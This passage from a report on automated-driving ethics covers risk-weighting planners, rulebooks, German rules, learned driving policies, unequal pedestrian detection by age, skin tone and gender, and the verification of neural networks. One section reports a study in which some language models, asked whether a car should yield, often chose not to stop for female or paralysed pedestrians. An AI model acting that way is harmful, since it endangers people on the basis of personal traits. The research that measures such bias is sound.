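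- **The worst-off:** J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1.
- **Responsibility:** J_R subtracts part of the risk of anyone who is responsible for the danger.
- **Maximum acceptable risk:** the planner rejects any trajectory above a cap R_max if it has a better alternative.

Suppose a car can pass a cyclist on two paths.

| | Path A | Path B |
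|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Occupant's risk | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Sum | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Difference | 0.03 | 0 |
| Cap of 0.035 | Excluded | Allowed |

A planner that minimises total risk picks path A, while one that protects the person at greatest risk picks path B. The cap excludes path A regardless of its other merits. If the planner adds J_B and J_E with equal weights, the total is 0.025 + 0.03 = 0.055 for path A and 0.03 for path B, so it picks B. It picks A only if the weight on equality is less than a sixth of the weight on total risk.

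Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the cap for society to agree on, and suggest that countries, or even individual users, might choose differently. Letting individual users choose is hard to defend, because an owner who lowered the equality weight would move risk from the occupant to a cyclist who had no say.

The equality term can also make everyone worse off. Suppose the only alternative to path A is a path C with a risk of 0.05 for both people. With equal weights on total risk and equality, C scores 0.05 and A scores 0.055. The planner picks C because its score is lower, although both the cyclist and the occupant would be safer on A.

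The term for the worst-off is based on harm, not risk, and this can change which path it favours. Suppose the probability of hitting the cyclist is 8% on path A and 6% on path B, with harm of 0.5 on either path. The occupant has a 5% chance of a crash on either path, with harm of 0.2 on A and 0.6 on B. These figures give the same risks as in the table. But the greatest possible harm is 0.5 on A and 0.6 on B, so the term favours A, even though A has the higher individual risk.

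The cap constrains the planner only when at least one candidate path satisfies it. A cap of 0.025 would exclude both paths, and the planner would then choose between them on risk, ignoring comfort and progress. In an example from Geisslinger and colleagues, the car can stay behind some cyclists, so the cap rules out a dangerous overtake. But a cap on each manoeuvre does not limit the total risk. If a fleet overtakes cyclists 100 million times a year, a cap of 1 in 100,000 still permits up to 1,000 serious injuries.

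To assign responsibility, the planner calculates the area that each road user could reach without breaking traffic rules. It treats someone who would be hit outside that area as partly responsible, with a share rᵢ between 0 and 1, and gives their risk less weight. Motorised road users always carry a small share because their mass endangers others. This method distinguishes between people by conduct and role, as the last sentence of Rule 9 does, and not by personal features.

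Discounting the risk to people who leave their permitted area can still be unfair. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for their life. It would also discount the risk to a child who chases a ball into the road, although German traffic regulations demand extra care around children.

The formula as printed also contains a slip. J_R is the plain sum of rᵢ · Rᵢ, while J_B divides by the number of road users. With four road users and rᵢ = 0.5, the responsible person's risk enters the cost with a factor of 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. Endangering that person would then lower the cost, which the researchers say must never happen. Dividing J_R by the number of road users as well fixes this.

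### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Some were recorded from real traffic, and others were constructed to be dangerous. They weighted all the principles equally and compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the risk to its own occupants, and a standard one, which ignores risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of people.

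Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. Occupants faced about the same risk with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, but pedestrians and cyclists faced much less with the ethical planner. They were still in more danger than occupants because a collision harms them more.

These results are weaker than they appear because the ethical planner was judged by the same risk estimates that it minimises. In the simulated crashes, which are a more independent test, total harm to people outside the car was similar for the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the small number of crashes and to inaccuracies in the risk model. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test. The planner also considered only uncertainty about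 where people would go, not errors in detecting them.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that the planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. It may rate cutting in from another driver's blind spot as safe, even though that driver has not seen the car coming. They also say the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would harm each side, but the harm formula accounts for these through its mass ratio.

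Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do. In 683 CommonRoad scenarios, they compared a version that balances everyone's perspective with one that considers only the car's. The balanced version increased the risk to the car by 7.5 to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. A third version, which considered only other people's perspectives, did worst overall because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others safer. The researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, so the percentages depend on those assumptions.

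### Whether a planner may consider frailty

Older people are often more easily injured than younger people, and a harm model could take this into account. Suppose a car must pass dangerously close to either a younger or an older person, and has a 0.02 probability of hitting whichever it passes. If a collision would injure the younger person with probability 0.5 and the older one with probability 0.8, the risks are 0.010 and 0.016. A planner that minimises risk therefore passes close to the younger person.

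One can argue that this is not the weighting by personal characteristics that letter (c) forbids, because an injury to either person counts the same. The planner uses age only to predict what will happen, as it does when it forecasts that a child will run. Letter (a) also requires the system to aim to reduce harm. In 10,000 such encounters the car would hit 200 people. If it always steered towards the younger person, 100 would be injured. If it ignored frailty and chose at random, 130 would be injured, 80 of them older people.

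On the other hand, Rule 9 expressly lists physical constitution, which includes how easily someone's bones break. Frailty can also outweigh a higher chance of a collision. Suppose the probability of hitting the younger person rises to 0.03. The risks are now 0.015 for the younger person and 0.016 for the older one, so the car still steers towards the younger person. If both had the same injury probability, it would steer towards the older person, so the difference in age alone makes the car take the path on which it is more likely to hit someone.

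A car can watch the child and correct its forecast, but it cannot correct its frailty estimate before a collision. It cannot observe how strong a particular person's bones are, so the estimate remains a generalisation about an age group.

The case for a ban is stronger under Rule 9 than under letter (c), where "weighting" can be read as covering only the value of a life. A manufacturer that wants to be sure of complying with both texts would ignore frailty when danger to life is unavoidable, and accept the extra injuries in the example. In ordinary traffic, the car can still slow down near older people, which protects them without steering it towards anyone else.

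### People before property

Geisslinger and colleagues comply with Rule 7 simply by leaving property damage out of the harm model. Their planner would drive through a fence to avoid even a small risk of injury. But when two paths are equally safe for people, the risk calculation doesn't favor the one that avoids hitting a fence or a dog.

Rulebooks can express the full ranking. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed them at the self-driving company nuTonomy and described them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rule r assigns each possible course of events x a number r(x), which is 0 if x complies fully and grows with the severity of the violation. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring harm to people by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

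A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x does better. If the rules form a single chain, the comparison works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Unlike a constraint, such an ordering always leaves a least bad option, even if every path hurts someone.

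Rule 7 puts people above animals and property but does not rank animals against property. A rulebook can also leave the order of those two open. If one path hits a dog and another hits a fence, and both are equally safe for people, the rulebook ranks neither above the other and the developer may choose. Censi and colleagues consider such gaps an advantage because a regulator can set the important priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers.

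A strict ordering is awkward when risks are estimates. If one path has an injury risk of 0.0100 and damages nothing, and another has a risk of 0.0099 and destroys a bus shelter, the car must destroy the shelter. No risk model is that precise, so a developer might treat risks within 0.001 of each other as equal. This can produce a cycle:

| | Injury risk | Property damage |
|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 0.0100 | €3,000 |
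| Path 2 | 0.0106 | €2,000 |
| Path 3 | 0.0112 | €1,000 |

If risks that differ by no more than 0.001 count as equal and the planner then picks the less damaging path, its preferences can form a cycle. Path 2 beats path 1 because their risks count as equal and path 2 does less damage, and path 3 beats path 2 for the same reason. But path 1 beats path 3 because its risk is lower by more than 0.001. Rounding every risk down to a fixed step, such as a multiple of 0.005, before comparing prevents cycles, although it treats risks as close as 0.0149 and 0.0151 as different.

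Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, express the German rule differently. They define the cost of an action as the number of people it is guaranteed to kill above the unavoidable minimum. If four actions would kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, their costs are 0, 4, 0 and 2, and the car must choose an action with zero cost. This goes beyond Rule 7, which ranks people above property but does not require a car to kill five people instead of seven. Choosing between those groups raises the question of offsetting. The definition is also too weak for real traffic, because an action that will probably, but not certainly, kill someone has zero cost.

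The ban on personal distinctions cannot be expressed in a rulebook, because each rule scores a single course of events, while trait invariance is a hyperproperty, which means that checking it requires comparing several courses of events. A developer can keep age out of every rule, but this ensures only trait blindness, not trait invariance.

In 2019 nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules for driverless operation in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Human safety came first, and they regarded all the other priorities as open to debate.

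A planning experiment shows how the ranking of collisions can change a car's path. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when its planner received input showing that two vehicles had appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. The car could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed 12.9 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side, at a higher speed than if it had swerved.

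Taken literally, this ordering would make a car choose a 40 km/h crash that is someone else's fault over a 5 km/h crash that is its own fault. That would be hard to reconcile with section 1e(2), which requires the system to reduce harm and does not mention fault. The Munich planner only gives less weight to a responsible person's risk, so a large enough difference in harm can still outweigh fault.

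### Occupants and outsiders

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to protect the people who buy or ride in their cars. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that a car should "save the one in the car" if it could be sure of saving only one person. Naumov and Yew note that the company later retracted this and said that German law did not permit deciding for one person and against another.

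The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), Germany's ordinance on approving and operating autonomous vehicles, covers cases where a car can avert a collision that endangers its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of other road users or uninvolved people. In these cases, number 1.1 of Annex 1 requires that protecting the people outside the car not rank below protecting its occupants.

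The most natural reading of the ordinance gives everyone the same weight. It does not require putting outsiders first, and the same annex gives the highest priority to the safety of occupants, other road users and uninvolved people. The commission had also rejected any duty to sacrifice oneself.

A planner that gives everyone's risk the same weight can still choose a path that puts one person in much more danger than another. Let k be the weight on the occupant's risk in the earlier example, so that the total weighted risk is 0.04 + 0.01k on path A and 0.03 + 0.03k on path B. A planner that weights the cyclist and the occupant equally (k = 1) picks path A, on which the cyclist faces four times the occupant's risk. It would pick path B only if it gave the occupant's risk less than half the weight of the cyclist's (k < 0.5).

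A selfish planner also picks path A, so an inspector cannot tell from this one choice whether a car favours its occupants. The inspector could raise the cyclist's risk on path A to 0.06. The risks would then sum to 0.07 on A and 0.06 on B, so a planner with equal weights would switch to B, while a selfish planner would stay with A.

### Dilemmas as a limit case

Planners like these do not need a definition of an unavoidable accident, because they use the same formula three seconds before an impact as they do half a second before. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the European expert group likewise treats dilemmas as "a limit case of risk management", partly because nobody may be able to say when ordinary risk management turns into a dilemma.

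By default, the expert group would accept whatever a car does in a dilemma if no reasonable earlier action could have prevented the dilemma and the car had followed the group's ethical and legal principles, including those on distributing risk, throughout the sequence leading to the crash. This test has a clear advantage over a rule that applies only once harm is unavoidable, because it also covers how the car drove earlier. For example, a car that slows down outside a school but not outside a care home would fail.

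However, the relative influence of p and H changes as a crash approaches. Three seconds ahead, the probability of a collision may be 0.001 on one path and 0.1 on another, so p largely decides the choice. Just before an unavoidable crash, p is close to 1 on every remaining path, so the planner mostly compares how badly the person in each path would be injured. A harm model that includes age would therefore have the most influence in the situations that letter (c) covers.

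The expert group also thought that letting a car actively decide to collide with a particular person might be ethically and legally impermissible. Yet a planner makes such a decision when it compares two paths that would each hit someone and takes the one it scores better, even if its behaviour is described as a "continuous statistical distribution of risk". The approach is more convincing for the many small choices that lead up to a crash than for the final choice of whom to hit.

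### Planners trained by imitation or reward

A network that outputs a path directly need not calculate any of these risks. In the simplest kind of imitation learning, training minimises

Σᵢ ‖π(xᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

where aᵢ is the path that a human driver took in scene xᵢ. The formula contains no collision probability, harm or person. Passing a cyclist 20 centimetres closer than the human driver did costs as much as passing 20 centimetres further away. The network copies whatever distribution of risk the drivers produced and adds errors of its own.

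Reward-based training can include risk explicitly. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the harm formula of Geisslinger and colleagues, together with their terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off, to train a driving policy by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. The policy earned rewards for progress and smooth driving, and its expected total risk cost D(π) had to stay below a limit η:

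maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

where J(π) is the expected total reward. During training, the algorithm multiplies any excess over the limit by a penalty factor, which it raises for as long as the policy exceeds the limit. Because dangerous moments are rare, the algorithm also replayed them more often than ordinary driving.

Li and Okhrin trained the policy on 1,300 recorded scenarios from Waymo's public dataset and tested it on 75 others. They compared a cost function covering the risk to all road users with a selfish one covering only the risk to the car. They also tried a simpler network with no memory of earlier moments. The table gives average risks for the strictest limit, η = 0.6, and, for comparison, those for a policy trained without a risk cost.

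| Policy | Cost function | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Full method | Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Full method | All road users | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| No memory | Selfish | 0.044 | 0.158 |
| No memory | All road users | 0.046 | 0.213 |

With the full method, the cost function that covered everyone reduced the risk to others and to the car itself. In one scenario, the policy without a risk cost tried to overtake a cyclist despite dense oncoming traffic, while the full method's policy stayed behind. But in the network without memory, the cost function that covered everyone led to more risk for others than the selfish one. Li and Okhrin attribute such results to ineffective training. Two developers could therefore adopt the same ethical formula and produce cars that treat cyclists very differently.

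The limit η is also weaker than a constraint on each action, because it applies to an average. If 99 drives have a risk cost of 0.5 and one has a cost of 10, the average is 0.595, which satisfies a limit of 0.6. In the tests, even the best policy produced three moments with both a high risk to others and less than two seconds to a possible collision.

Li and Okhrin assumed reliable perception and gave the policy the positions and speeds of up to eight vehicles and four pedestrians or cyclists, rather than camera images. The policy chose a target speed, a sideways position and a planning time, and conventional software turned these into a path. The input could reveal a person's age only indirectly, through how they moved. A camera-based network would receive much more information about each person, and the risk cost would not stop it from using that information.

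Once training is over, the risk formula plays no part in driving. This could matter legally, because section 3(8) of the German ordinance requires an autonomous vehicle to weigh the risks to all affected legal interests and then carry out a manoeuvre that matches the result. A network arguably does this implicitly if its manoeuvres match the result of such a weighing. On a stricter reading, the vehicle must actually weigh the risks, and a network that goes straight from images to steering would not comply.

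An inspector can still use the formula to judge a network from outside, by calculating the risks of the path it chose and of the alternatives. In the cyclist example, repeated choices of path A over B would be evidence of how the network trades the cyclist's safety against the occupant's. The result would depend on the inspector's own forecasts and harm model.

A developer can also combine the two approaches by letting a network propose paths and an explicit planner choose among them. Rulebooks allow a similar division, with written safety rules ranked above learned preferences, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle. An explicit planner makes the final choice readable, but it can only choose from the paths the network proposes. Suppose the network proposes gaps of 1.0 to 1.5 metres beside younger cyclists and 0.7 to 1.0 metres beside older ones. A planner that always takes the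 widest gap would apply the same rule to both groups but pass the older cyclists half a metre closer.

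## Unequal detection of pedestrians

A planner that gives everyone's risk the same weight can still endanger some groups more than others, because it can only protect people the perception module has detected. If the module detects adults sooner than children, the car brakes later for children.

### From late detection to a harder impact

A pedestrian detector is usually a neural network that draws boxes around the people in a camera image and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards every box with a score below some threshold, since the car would otherwise brake for shadows and litter bins. The standard measure of a detector's failures is the miss rate, the share of pedestrians without a matching box. A box usually counts as a match if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of the area the two cover together.

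Unbalanced training data can lower scores for some groups, because training reduces the network's total error over all examples and groups with more examples have more influence on the result. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) labelled pedestrians by skin tone in BDD100K, a collection of American street scenes, and counted about 3.5 with lighter skin for every one with darker skin. Scores also depend on size and contrast. A child takes up fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, and someone in dark clothes at night stands out less from the background.

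A high threshold can widen the gap. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* compared people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, with people seen from behind. Raising the CSP detector's threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased its overall miss rate from 13% to 52%. The miss rate for people seen from the side was already 5.8 percentage points higher than for people seen from behind, and the difference grew to 13.6 points.

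Since a car takes many images per second, it will often find a person it missed at first, but by then it has less distance left for braking. Here is a hypothetical example. At night, a detector recognises people only once they are 80 pixels tall in the image. A person of height H at distance d appears f · H / d pixels tall, where f depends on the camera and is 1,000 pixels here. The car is the one from the earlier braking example, which drives at 50 km/h, needs half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If it cannot stop in time, its impact speed is

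v_impact = √(v² − 2a · (d − v · r))

where v is its original speed, a the deceleration, r the reaction time and d the distance at which it detects the person.

| | Adult | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.75 m | 1.20 m |
| Distance at detection | 21.9 m | 15.0 m |
| Distance left after reacting | 14.9 m | 8.1 m |
| Result | Stops 2.9 m short | Hits the child at 29 km/h |

The detector applies the same 80-pixel limit to everyone, and the car brakes equally hard in both cases. At 30 km/h, the car would need only 8.5 metres to stop and would hit neither pedestrian. The manufacturer could therefore protect the child by improving the detector or making the car drive more slowly at night.

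### Skin tone, age and gender

Wilson and colleagues compared skin tones using the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how easily it burns in the sun. They left out people who were too small in the image to classify reliably. They ran eight versions of two common detectors and measured average precision, a score that is higher when a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms.

The result depends on how closely a box has to fit the person. With a required overlap of 75%, the average score was 67.1 for people with lighter skin and 55.9 for people with darker skin. With the usual 50%, they were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors therefore found people in both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around people with darker skin. An inaccurate box can matter if the car uses it to estimate how far away someone is, but missing the person is much worse.

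The gap under the strict standard remained when Wilson and colleagues excluded partly hidden people. It reversed in the night images, but those contained only 15 people with darker skin. They also retrained one detector so that errors on people with darker skin counted three times as much. The strict score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker skin and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter skin, so most of the gap remained.

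*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) evaluated 33 detection methods on street photographs containing 589 pedestrians, 7% of whom were children. On average, the methods missed children 1.3 times as often as adults, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The 24 most accurate methods all missed children more often than adults. The methods also missed slightly more women than men, but this difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the 33 methods were deep neural networks, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current detectors.

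In a larger study, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors based on deep networks. They added labels to four collections of driving images, including 20,115 for age and 16,070 for gender. They reported that the detectors' miss rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and 7.52 points higher for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin.

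The finding on age held up, but the finding on skin tone, which gave the first version its title, did not. In the later version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li and colleagues report average miss rates of 43.9% for children and 23.8% for adults. The rates are 29.7% for darker skin and 30.2% for lighter skin, a difference that is not significant and is in the opposite direction from the original finding. The new skin-tone result agrees with what Wilson and colleagues found at the usual 50% overlap. However, both studies use skin-tone labels from the same image collection, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent.

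The later version also compares day and night:

| Average miss rate | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The eight detectors found men and women equally well by day. At night, all of them missed more women than men, and the difference was significant for six. Daytime images alone would not have shown this.

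A detector can have a small gap between children and adults and still miss many children. CSP had the smallest gap in this study, at 12.7 points, but missed half of the children, while Faster R-CNN had a gap of 20.8 points and missed only a quarter. Similarly, Brandão found that the best method missed children almost twice as often as adults but still detected more children than the next-best method. Choosing a detector by its gap alone could therefore endanger the children it was meant to protect, a weakness it shares with risk parity.

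### Newer detectors, lidar and end-to-end networks

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines how posture, rather than age or skin tone, affects detection. It covers 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities and eight detectors, including YOLOv12, a recent general-purpose model. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with their legs apart or bent. Hiding a joint in the lower body, as a parked car might, raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 points, compared with 4.7 points for the eyes, ears or nose. The differences between postures remained among people who appeared large in the image. Detectors that missed fewer people overall generally had smaller gaps, so reducing a detector's overall miss rate may also make it fairer.

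Lidar does not depend on daylight, so it should reduce the gaps that come from poor lighting. *TriBand-BEV* (2026), which describes a lidar-only detector, mentions bias between groups as a known problem of camera-based detection. In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024), lidar-based detectors found more pedestrians than camera-based ones, and their performance depended less on a person's distance and apparent size but more on speed and other attributes of the pedestrian. Being small is still a disadvantage with lidar. A child of 1.20 metres with an adult's proportions has less than half the frontal area of an adult of 1.75 metres, so the child reflects fewer than half as many laser pulses at the same distance.

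An end-to-end network may have no list of detected people, so researchers have to infer from its driving whether it responds to them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) measured how much six driving policies benefited from seeing a pedestrian who required a reaction. The benefit ranged from 0.00 to 0.10 on a safety scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.57 for the human driver's path. Seeing the pedestrian prevented a collision about as often as it caused one. The policies were planning for recorded scenes, so they could not correct their mistakes as they drove.

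*Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) added rendered pedestrians who moved dangerously. The average driving score of seven end-to-end models fell from 88.8 to 47.4. The models still kept to the drivable area but collided more often. These results don't compare groups of pedestrians, but they show that a policy could treat children and adults alike because it hardly reacts to either.

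Software can also detect a person and then fail to stop. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose language models, which some researchers want to use for driving decisions. Each model read 3,157 descriptions of real scenes in which a pedestrian intended to cross, with a trait such as gender or disability added, and decided whether the car should stop. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped in 92% of scenes when gender was not mentioned, but in only 61% when the pedestrian was female and 10% when the pedestrian was paralysed. GPT-4o stopped almost every time, and its few significant differences were as small as half a percentage point.

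The word "paralysed" may have led the model to predict that the person could not step into the road, which would not be a judgement about the person's worth. It is harder to think of a prediction that would explain the result for women.

Yoldas and colleagues also tested image-based models, using only scenes in which the model had judged that the pedestrian wanted to cross and that the car needed to stop. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7% of the people it classed as having fair skin and none it classed as having very dark skin. Other differences between the scenes could explain part of this. All the tests used single images or texts, and none of the models was a deployed driving system. Waymo's software contains a vision-language model, so the results are a good reason to test such components, but they are not evidence that Waymo's discriminates.

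The model that wrote the scene descriptions mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times, although the prompt had not asked for it, and the researchers had to delete these mentions by hand. This matters for any stack that passes scene descriptions to a planner.

### From benchmarks to real cars

The labels for age, gender and skin tone in these detector studies are guesses from photographs. Brandão assigned every label alone. Li and colleagues used two annotators, who agreed closely, but their agreement does not show that the labels are correct. The age labels distinguish only children from adults, so older people are grouped with other adults. Li and colleagues left out disability because annotators cannot identify it reliably in such images. The commission's ban covers age and physical constitution, so these studies do not separately measure detection for some of the groups the ban is meant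 to protect.

Age is also hard to separate from body size. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they are small in the image, and show that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would show whether anything else is involved. Children who go undetected face the same risk whatever the cause, but knowing the cause would help an engineer decide between a sharper camera and more training images of children.

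The biggest difficulty is that benchmarks count misses in single images, while a car captures many images of the same person. The average miss rates are 43.9% for children and 23.8% for adults. If misses in successive images were independent, the probability of five in a row would be 0.439⁵, or 1.6%, for a child and 0.238⁵, or 0.08%, for an adult. Both would be much safer than the single-image figures suggest, but the child would be about twenty times as likely as the adult to remain undetected, rather than about twice. If the cause of a miss persists, as darkness does, repeated images help much less. The single-image figures therefore cannot be converted into a crash rate, or even into the ratio between two groups' crash rates.

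Production cars also differ from the research detectors. Many combine several sensors, and manufacturers rarely disclose which detectors they use. Crash data from deployed fleets would be better evidence, but no operator appears to publish its crashes by the age, gender or skin tone of the people hit. German law requires owners of autonomous vehicles to store certain data, but these do not describe the people hit either. Police reports usually record a victim's age and gender, so an authority could combine the two sources. It would still need to know how many children and adults the cars had passed, because ten collisions with children would be a higher rate in a fleet that mostly drives on motorways and passes few children.

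### The cost of overlooking a person

Even a detector with accurate probabilities needs a rule for turning them into a decision. The usual one is the Bayes decision rule, which picks the most probable class. If a network gives part of an image a 51% probability of being road and a 49% probability of being a person, the rule labels it road.

Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, explain that this is one case of a more general rule. Let p(y | x) be the probability that image x shows class y, and c(k, y) the cost of choosing class k when the truth is y. The software chooses the class k with the lowest expected cost:

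Σ_y c(k, y) · p(y | x)

The Bayes rule assigns every mistake a cost of 1. It makes the fewest mistakes, but it treats mistaking a person for road as no worse than the reverse. If mistaking a person for road costs 100 and the reverse costs 1, the expected cost in the example is 49 for "road" and 0.51 for "person", so the software chooses "person". It would do so whenever the probability of a person exceeded about 1%.

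A developer who uses the default sets these costs equal, perhaps without noticing. Chan and colleagues instead based them on an online survey of the public, in which 520 people gave 5,045 answers about how serious it would be to mistake one kind of object for another, compared with mistaking a car for a bus. They assigned each participant the perspective of either a passenger in the car or a road user outside it. They then applied the average costs to a network that labels every pixel of a street scene.

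| Source of the costs | People overlooked within 46.5 m | Share of "person" pixels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes rule | 745 | 88.2% |
| Outside perspective | 607 | 86.2% |
| Passenger perspective | 534 | 85.0% |

The public's weighting of detection errors led the software to overlook fewer people but raise more false alarms. A car that brakes for people who aren't there is annoying and puts its occupants and the drivers behind it at risk. The choice of weights therefore distributes risk between people inside and outside the car before the planner compares any paths.

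The costs from the outside perspective protected pedestrians less well than those from the passenger perspective. Participants with the outside perspective rated mistaking a person for road as about 320,000 times as serious as confusing a car with a bus, compared with 55,000 times for those with the passenger perspective. But they also gave higher costs to the opposite mistakes, which partly cancelled out the extra caution because only the relative size of the costs affects the decision. Chan and colleagues recommend showing participants the consequences of their answers, which seems essential if such a survey is to guide a real system.

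High penalties for overlooking people are one way to implement Rule 7, which puts people before property. They can be set without information about age or gender, because the survey had a single class for all humans. They may also narrow the gaps between groups, since they work like a lower confidence threshold. A lower threshold only for children would be harder to apply, because the software would have to recognise a child before it had decided that anyone was there.

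### Whether unequal detection breaks the law

I think a detection error like the one in the hypothetical example falls outside the personal-features rule. Letter (c) of the German statute applies only once danger to life is unavoidable, and the car failed to detect the child while it could still have stopped. Once it had detected the child, it braked as hard as it would have for anyone. One could argue that an undetected person has a weight of zero because the planner's cost function has no term for them, but an error of this kind does not assign any value to the child's life. The case would be different if a manufacturer deliberately lowered the confidence scores for one group, because its system would then provide for unequal treatment.

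Indirect discrimination is a closer match. It occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. The 80-pixel limit looks neutral but puts children at a disadvantage. The manufacturer could argue that it needs the limit to avoid false alarms, but this would be a weak justification if a slightly better camera solved the problem.

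Germany's General Equal Treatment Act prohibits indirect discrimination mainly in employment and in access to goods and services. The Act might help a customer whom a driverless taxi repeatedly fails to recognise at the kerb. A pedestrian whom the taxi runs over probably could not rely on it, because they are not seeking a service from the operator. Article 3 of the Basic Law binds public authorities, including the one that approves the car, but does not directly bind manufacturers. Its specially protected traits include gender, race and disability but not age, for which the evidence of unequal detection is strongest. Age falls only under the article's general guarantee of equality before the law.

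Traffic law's duty to take extra care around children protects them better. A car that regularly detects children too late to stop violates this duty, however well it detects adults. Proving the violation requires only evidence of how the car responds to children, not a comparison between groups.

No traffic rule requires extra care around people with darker skin. Suppose an authority accepts up to 3 collisions per 10 million pedestrians passed, and a car hits 1 in 10 million pedestrians with lighter skin and 2 in 10 million with darker skin. The car meets the authority's standard for both groups, yet it is twice as dangerous to pedestrians with darker skin. The European expert group's condition is that no category of road user should face more risk than from conventional driving. That would rule this car out only if human drivers hit fewer than 2 in 10 million pedestrians with darker skin.

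## Proving properties of neural driving networks

Miss rates and crash counts describe only recorded situations, whereas a proof covers every input in a defined set, including inputs that no tester has tried. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, but mostly for networks much smaller than those that drive cars. They also have to define the input set mathematically, which is especially hard when the property concerns a pedestrian's age.

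### What a proof contains

To prove a property of a network, engineers specify a set of inputs and a condition that the network's output must meet for every input in the set. For a braking network, the set might contain every distance from 5 to 10 metres combined with every speed from 20 to 50 km/h, and the condition might be that the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared or harder. A program called a solver then searches the set for an input that violates the condition. If it shows that none exists, the property holds. If it finds one, engineers can run the network on this counterexample to confirm the violation. The solver may also run out of time before reaching either result.

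The neurons make these proofs difficult. The most common type in this research, the ReLU, outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. It is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. If engineers knew the state of every neuron, they could reduce the network to one linear formula and check it with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

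Exact methods search these combinations without trying each one. Guy Katz and colleagues published the best-known early method, Reluplex, in 2017. It extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming. It first lets neurons violate the max(0, z) rule, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into an active and an inactive case only when repairs keep failing. When a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, later solvers such as NeuralSAT also record the states that caused it and skip every other combination that contains them.

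Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original proofs took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three solvers each settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

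Much of this progress comes from bound propagation, which calculates a range for each neuron, layer by layer, instead of its exact state. The ranges always contain the true values but can be too wide. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, give a small example. Let x₁ lie between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and let the network compute

y = 1 − 0.1 · max(0, x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1 · max(0, x₁ − 6x₂)

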